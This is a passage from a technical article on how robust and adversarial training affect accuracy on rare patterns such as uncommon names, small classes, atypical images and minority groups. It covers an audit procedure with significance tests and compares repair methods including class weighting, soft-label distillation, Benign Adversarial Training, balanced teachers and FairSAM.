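The danger is greater than this suggests for three reasons. First, context can favour the common word. If "beauty" is 100 times as common as the name and also fits the sentence 100 times as well, the combined ratio is 10,000, and the better guess is that the name is a typo. Second, keyboard noise picks from about five neighbouring keys instead of 26 letters, which lowers the threshold to about a fifth for pairs such as "Jill" and "kill". Third, if the name never appears in the training data, the only examples of its spelling are misspellings of "beauty", however mild the noise.

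Spelling correctors sometimes replace rare words with common ones. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) describes one that changed "Beatty" to "Beauty" and "Riddle" to "Middle" in Wikipedia articles, often repeatedly, because a name that occurs once in an article tends to recur. *Logion* (2023), a system for finding copying errors in ancient Greek texts, considers both how improbable a word is and whether changing one letter gives a much likelier word, because improbability alone would flag genuine rare words. The second check spares rare words that are not one letter away from a common word, but it offers less protection to a name like Beatty, which is one letter away from "Beauty".

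Some common words differ by only one letter. *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (Wali and Nisioi, 2025) reports that Hausa writers often replace the language's hooked letters with plain ones. Replacing a hooked "y" turns "this is my daughter" into "this is my elder sister". Adding this replacement to training text as noise can make a label wrong, as deleting "not" can, but leaving it out means the model isn't trained on an error that people often make.

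In Wali and Nisioi's tests, noise lowered GPT-5.4's F1 score for finding names in Hausa from 0.64 to 0.19, and automatically correcting the input raised it only to 0.37. The experiment did not test robust training.

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues made the closest measurement of robust training. They fine-tuned BLOOM, a 7-billion-parameter model, to find names in text with simulated keyboard errors. The table compares its F1 scores with those after fine-tuning on clean text.

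| Language | Clean test text | Noisy test text |
|---|---|---|
| English | 45.7 → 43.5 | 39.6 → 40.1 |
| Spanish | 66.4 → 64.4 | 56.8 → 59.5 |
| French | 62.2 → 60.0 | 53.1 → 54.7 |

The gap between clean and noisy scores shrank in all three languages, but in English about four fifths of the change came from a drop in the clean score. The noisy training set contained no separate clean copies, and adding some might have reduced this loss. These scores combine rare and common names, as do the dialect scores for Llama-2, where misspelled text improved name recognition in German and Italian. Noise training could plausibly harm recognition of rare names and of words that differ by one letter, but none of these tests scored either separately before and after noise training.

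### Why the image results point the other way

Robust training has mostly hurt performance on rare patterns in images, but has often helped in text. The experiments differ in more than the type of input. The image studies mainly tested adversarial training and measured performance on small or hard classes that were present in the training data. The dialect studies used random letter errors and measured performance on whole language varieties that were absent from the training data.

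The Swiss German word "sunnig" means the same as the standard German "sonnig" and needs the same answer, so a model improves when it treats the two alike. But treating a rare kind of animal like the common one it resembles causes errors, because the two need different answers. The same is true of rare names, so a gain on Swiss German is weak evidence that a model still recognizes a name like Beatty.

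## Checking for losses on rare patterns and repairing them

Robust training has improved performance on some rare patterns and worsened it on others, so a developer can't assume either result for a new dataset. The developer has to train an ordinary model as well as the robust one, then compare them on enough examples of each rare pattern to distinguish a real loss from chance variation. Which repair to try depends on what caused the loss.

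### The audit, in order

1. Before training, choose the slices: small classes, groups of people or texts, combinations that break a common correlation, and examples like those that models have to memorize. For each slice, write down the largest acceptable loss.
2. Train the ordinary and the robust model several times each from different random seeds, with the same data and the same number of training steps.
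3. Score every slice on clean examples and on corrupted copies of the same examples.
4. Compare the two models example by example, counting the answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.
5. Have people check the labels of the examples on which only one model was right.

Choosing a test slice after training can make the robust model appear to have lost accuracy on rare patterns when it hasn't. If a developer builds the slice from images that the ordinary model got right, the robust model cannot score higher than the ordinary model and may score lower. Developers should therefore pick out atypical examples using scores from networks other than the two being compared.

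Test examples have no memorization score, because no model was trained on them. Xu and colleagues instead used Feldman and Zhang's measure of how much a training image influences accuracy on a test image. They put a test image in the atypical slice if an atypical training image had an influence above 0.15 on it. For the typical slice, they dropped images with an influence above 0.02 and images that ordinary networks got right less than 80% of the time. The second filter guarantees high accuracy on the typical slice, which creates part of the gap between the slices. Only differences between models within a slice are informative.

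Estimating these scores takes a lot of compute. Even with 100 networks, each trained on a random 70% of the data, a memorization score has a standard error of up to 0.11. That is precise enough to find examples with scores above 0.5, but not to distinguish a score of 0.15 from zero.

The developer should also decide in advance when to stop training. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Xu and colleagues, a model given plain adversarial training classified 29.5% of clean atypical images correctly at the checkpoint (saved version) that best resisted attacks, and 40.1% at the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy. A developer who audited only the most attack-resistant checkpoint would attribute to the training method a loss that came largely from the stopping rule.

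### How many examples are enough

Suppose that a slice has 200 examples and the ordinary model gets 140 of them right. The robust model loses 15 of those and gains five others, a net fall of five points. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains among $n$ examples, the standard error of the change is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{\sqrt{19.5}}{200}\approx 2.2\text{ points},$$

so the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 0.7 points to one of 9.3. Testing the models on two different sets of 200 would roughly double the standard error, to 4.7 points, because one set could happen to be harder.

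The sign test uses only the 20 examples whose result changed. If the robust model were neither better nor worse on this slice, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, would then have a probability of $p=0.041$, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. A split of 14 to 6 would give $p=0.115$.

With 50 examples, the test would detect a true five-point loss only about 6% of the time. At the same rates, the developer would expect about four losses and one gain, and even five losses with no gains would give $p=0.063$. With 200 examples, the test would detect the loss a little over half the time, and with 400, more than 80% of the time. Finding no significant difference on a small slice is therefore almost no evidence that the slice is unaffected.

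Testing many slices produces false alarms. Among 20 independent slices on which nothing has changed, the chance that at least one shows $p<0.05$ can reach $1-0.95^{20}=64\%$. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0025. Splits of 15 to 5 and 17 to 3 ($p=0.0026$) then no longer count as significant, but 18 to 2 ($p=0.0004$) does. Such a strict limit makes real losses easy to miss, so it is usually better to use the first test as a screen, retest the suspicious slices on new examples, and correct only for the number retested.

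These calculations account for the choice of test examples but not for random variation between training runs, so they are enough only for judging one finished model. To judge the training method, the developer needs the change for each pair of seeds. If five pairs change by −5, −1, −8, −3 and −6 points, the average is −4.6, with a 95% interval from about −8 to −1 for these test examples. Counting the five runs as 1,000 separate examples would overstate the certainty of the result.

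Some of the apparent losses may come from wrong labels. Suppose reviewers find that six of the 15 lost examples were mislabelled and that the robust model answered them correctly. The count becomes nine losses and 11 gains, which removes the apparent harm. Reviewers should check the gains as well, since correcting only the losses would favour the robust model, and they should not know which model gave which answer.

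### Matching the repair to the cause

The pattern of errors often suggests a cause. The next table gives a first repair for each cause, and the rest of this section explains the methods.

| What the audit finds | Likely cause | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| The slice recovers when training noise is weaker | Noise makes the pattern look like a common one | Weaker noise or more clean examples |
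| The model mistakes a small class for large ones | It favours common classes when unsure | Correction for class size, then a balanced teacher |
| The model confuses two similar classes of equal size | Robust training removed details that separate them | Class weights, or less adversarial training |
| Atypical examples do better at a later checkpoint | Training stopped too early | Longer training or Benign Adversarial Training |
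| One group loses more accuracy under noise | Noise hides more of what the model uses for that group | Group weights or FairSAM |
| Rare forms disappear before classification | A filter or spelling corrector removes them | Running it only on noisy inputs |

### Weaker noise and more examples

The easiest repair is to use weaker noise, because it needs only another training run. The developer can train at several strengths and keep the strongest one at which every slice stays within its limit. Weaker noise lowers accuracy on heavily corrupted inputs. Adding more clean examples to the mixture may avoid this loss, since Kireev and colleagues found that leaving half of the images clean raised accuracy on corrupted images too. The developer can also keep both models and use the robust one only when a detector finds noise, though the detector will make mistakes.

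When a lost pattern has few examples, the most direct repair is to collect more. This takes time and labelling, and it only slightly raises the noise that the pattern can tolerate. By the earlier formula for the limit on $\sigma$, if a pattern is 5,000 times rarer than its neighbour, increasing the number of examples tenfold raises the limit by 17%.

Adding data of every kind is less effective at closing gaps. In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) report CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. A network trained with TRADES classified 52.5% of images correctly on average and 23.2% in its worst class. A different network, trained with a million generated images, scored 61.0% and 33.8%. The second network did better on both measures, but the gap between them was still 27 points, compared with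 29 for the first. On Tiny-ImageNet, a network trained with 50 million generated images classified no images correctly in its worst class under attack.

### Class weights, perturbation sizes and softer labels

When a class is hard to recognize but not scarce, a developer can make its errors count for more. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, calculate the weights from the classes' current losses. If $R_k$ is the loss on class $k$, $\bar R$ is the average over $K$ classes and $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ is the variance between classes, the weight is

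$$w_k=\frac{1}{K}\left[1+\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}}\,\big(R_k-\bar R\big)\right],$$

where $\eta$ limits how far the weights may depart from equality. With two classes whose losses are 0.5 and 1.5, and $\eta=0.25$, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. If $\eta$ were above 1, the formula would give the easier class a negative weight and reward mistakes on it. Zhi and colleagues do find that training often fails when $\eta$ is large, although they attribute this to excessive caution.

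On CIFAR-10, their method raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 18.8% to 32.3% compared with plain adversarial training, and lowered the average by only 0.4 points. But average clean accuracy fell from 83.8% to 80.6%, and worst-class clean accuracy rose by just one point. On CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 1% to 2%, which is one more correctly classified image out of 100.

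Some methods also change the size of the perturbation for each class. A larger limit for a hard class makes the network protect a wider region around that class's examples, which takes space from neighbouring classes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjust the labels instead in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*. A sharper, more certain label trains the network harder on its class. In one experiment, the researchers replaced labels that were 80% certain for every class with labels 95% certain for hard classes and 65% certain for easy ones. Accuracy under attack rose from 24.2% to 30.2% in one of the two hardest classes and from 30.9% to 39.1% in the other, while the average hardly changed. The network probably becomes less confident on the easy classes, so a system with confidence thresholds would need new ones.

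The full method, ABSLD, takes soft labels from a larger robust network and adjusts their softness during training. The table gives average accuracy, then worst-class accuracy, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% / 86.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Plain adversarial | 84.0% / 63.9% | 46.4% / 16.8% |
| Balance Adversarial Training (class weights) | 86.7% / 72.3% | 48.2% / 20.7% |
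| WAT (weights that favour the worst class) | 81.1% / 69.4% | 46.0% / 29.5% |
| DAFA (weights and perturbation sizes) | 82.1% / 67.6% | 48.1% / 29.0% |
| RSLAD (soft labels, no class adjustment) | 82.9% / 66.3% | 51.3% / 25.5% |
| ABSLD (softness set by class) | 83.0% / 68.1% | 50.3% / 31.0% |

RSLAD is the fairest comparison for ABSLD because it also learns from a larger network. Setting the softness by class raises accuracy on the worst class under attack by 5.5 points over RSLAD and lowers average accuracy by one point.

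The methods rank differently on clean and attacked images. Among the adversarial methods, Balance Adversarial Training does best on the worst class of clean images but second worst under attack. Ordinary training still beats it by 14 points on the worst clean class. A developer who expects no attackers should therefore consider dropping adversarial training before trying to make it fairer. None of these comparisons used blur or grain. A developer could apply class weights to the loss just as easily when training with noise augmentation, but would have to test the result.

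Weights based on training results can also favour the wrong class. Jin and colleagues found that the weakest class in training was not always the weakest in testing, and that two reweighting methods widened this mismatch. Setting the weights from a separate validation set should help. Their method penalizes confusions between classes instead. It puts the error rates in a table where each column adds up to one class's total error, then penalizes the table's spectral norm, a measure of overall size that closely follows the largest column. After two passes of fine-tuning, one network's worst-class accuracy on clean images rose from 75.4% to 80.2%, while its average fell from 89.0% to 88.7%.

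### Benign Adversarial Training for atypical examples

Benign Adversarial Training, the method that Xu and colleagues designed to skip only the harmful atypical images, reduces the weight of those that resemble another class. If a training image has a high memorization score and the network misclassifies its attacked copy, the weight is

$$w=e^{-\alpha q},$$

where $q$ is the probability that the network gives to its wrong answer. All other images have a weight of 1. With $q=0.9$, the weight is 0.41 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.17 for $\alpha=2$. A second term in the loss pulls typical images of the same class together in the network's internal features and pushes different classes apart.

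The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100. The last column covers all images under attack.

| Training | Clean, all | Clean, typical | Clean, atypical | Attacked, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, most robust checkpoint | 56.9% | 90.6% | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Adversarial, best clean checkpoint | 57.8% | 88.3% | 40.1% | 21.9% |
| Benign, $\alpha=1$ | 59.5% | 92.3% | 36.3% | 27.3% |
| Benign, $\alpha=2$ | 59.3% | 92.3% | 33.1% | 27.4% |

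For a developer who needs resistance to attacks, the benign version with $\alpha=1$ is clearly better than the most robust ordinary checkpoint. If accuracy on atypical clean images matters most, longer plain training beats the benign version by 3.8 points on CIFAR-100 and requires no memorization scores. On 50 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, however, the benign version was also more accurate on atypical images, at 48.4% against 44.7%.

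The method also down-weights some rare examples by design, such as a correctly labeled plate that looks like an apple. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy on atypical images by 3.2 points. The audit should include a separate score for such look-alikes.

### A balanced teacher for tail classes

*Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) shows why class size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Suppose two features average 1 in a common class and −1 in a class one fifth as common, each with a standard deviation of 1. By the paper's formulas, the best ordinary classifier gets 20% of clean rare examples wrong, while the classifier that best withstands shifts of up to 0.5 per feature gets 39% of the same examples wrong. With classes of equal size, both error rates are 8%. The attack weakens the features, so the classifier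 relies more on which class is common.

Their repair first builds a balanced dataset by repeating images from small classes and dropping some from large ones. If the largest class has 5,000 images and the smallest has 100, every class ends up with 2,500, so each image in the smallest class appears 25 times. A teacher network trains adversarially on this dataset. A second network of the same design then trains on all the original data, with a correction for class size, and learns to match the teacher's predictions.

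The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a size ratio of 50, at each method's most robust checkpoint. Wu, Liu and colleagues developed the RoBal method in their study of tail classes.

| Training | Clean, all classes | Clean, smallest class | Attacked, smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 52.7% | 12.7% | 1.0% |
| With correction for class size | 68.4% | 63.2% | 22.0% |
| RoBal | 70.5% | 70.4% | 33.1% |
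| With balanced teacher | 70.8% | 73.8% | 36.9% |

Correcting for class size produces most of the recovery and is much simpler than adding a teacher. Cho and colleagues report a 20.3-point gain over RoBal on the smallest class under attack, but that compares the final checkpoints, by which time RoBal had dropped to 15.9%. At the best checkpoints, the gain is 3.8 points.

The balanced dataset is a poor substitute for the full one. A network trained only on it scored 35.7% on CIFAR-100, about ten points below the final network. The teacher also can't supply patterns that were never in the data. When the largest CIFAR-100 class was 50 times the size of the smallest, the final network still correctly classified only 14.8% of clean images from the ten smallest classes.

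### FairSAM for groups under corruption

*FairSAM* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested performance across groups of people when inputs had natural corruptions, a case the repairs above did not cover. The method extends sharpness-aware minimization, which perturbs a network's weights, rather than its inputs, during training. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. FairSAM also gives two groups the same total influence and, within each group, gives more weight to examples with a high loss at the perturbed weights.

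The networks were trained only on clean images. One task was to judge whether celebrities in CelebA had big noses, with age as the group attribute. In moderate artificial snow, FairSAM raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group, about a quarter of the test images, from 63.1% to 69.8%. Accuracy for the other group fell from 84.6% to 81.8%, and the overall score barely changed. On hair colour under Gaussian noise, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 91.4% for the disadvantaged group and fell by 2.3 points for the other group. But the published averages imply that this disadvantaged group made up about 61% of the test images, so the second result doesn't concern a rare group.

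Dai and colleagues rank methods by how much the accuracy lost to noise differs between groups. Like the fairness sum for text models, this score can improve when a group does worse. On the nose task, the difference fell from 7.5 points to 1.0, and more than two fifths of that change came from the advantaged group losing more accuracy to noise.

FairSAM needs group labels for the training images, and the tests covered only two groups at a time. The comparison also leaves out networks trained on noisy images, the obvious alternative. Dai and colleagues say that results usually varied by less than 0.1% between runs, but when they tested different settings on another face dataset, accuracy on corrupted images varied by around three points at some of them. Small differences between the methods may therefore be due to chance.

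### Filters and spelling correctors

A denoising filter or spelling corrector leaves the model unchanged, but it can erase a rare form, such as the name "Beatty", before the model receives it. Training the model further cannot recover the erased form.

A corrector's break-even misspelling rate, $w/(w+s)$, can differ greatly between slices. The corrector in the earlier example reduced errors in ordinary text when more than 1.2% of words were misspelled. If it changes 20% of correctly spelled rare surnames and repairs 80% of misspelled ones, it reduces errors in those surnames only when more than 20% of them are misspelled.

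The audit should therefore run each slice with the corrector on and off. A list of protected names helps when the developer knows those names in advance. Otherwise, the system can give the model both the original and the corrected text, which makes the input longer and requires a model trained to use both.

### When a loss should block the model

The decision should rest on the limit that the developer set before training and on the 95% interval for the change:

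- If the whole interval lies beyond the limit, the loss is too large and the developer should block the model.
- If the whole interval lies within the limit, the slice passes.
- If the interval includes the limit, the developer needs more examples. Until then, the model should stay out of use wherever an error on that slice could cause serious harm.

If the limit is a loss of three points, the result for the earlier slice of 200 examples is inconclusive, because the interval for its loss runs from 0.7 to 9.3 points. Even when gains and losses balance exactly, a slice where 10% of the answers change needs about 430 examples to rule out a loss of three points and so pass.

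The loss on a slice should be measured on that slice's own mixture of clean and noisy inputs. If robust training lowers clean accuracy on a slice by five points and raises noisy accuracy by ten, users gain when more than a third of the inputs with that pattern are noisy. Gains on other slices should not count towards this decision, because common patterns would then nearly always outweigh rare ones.

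A small change in accuracy is also not enough if accuracy was poor to begin with. Each slice needs a minimum accuracy, and a model that falls below it should not handle those inputs, whether or not robust training caused the problem. If the system can reliably recognize such inputs, it can send them to a person and use the model for the rest.
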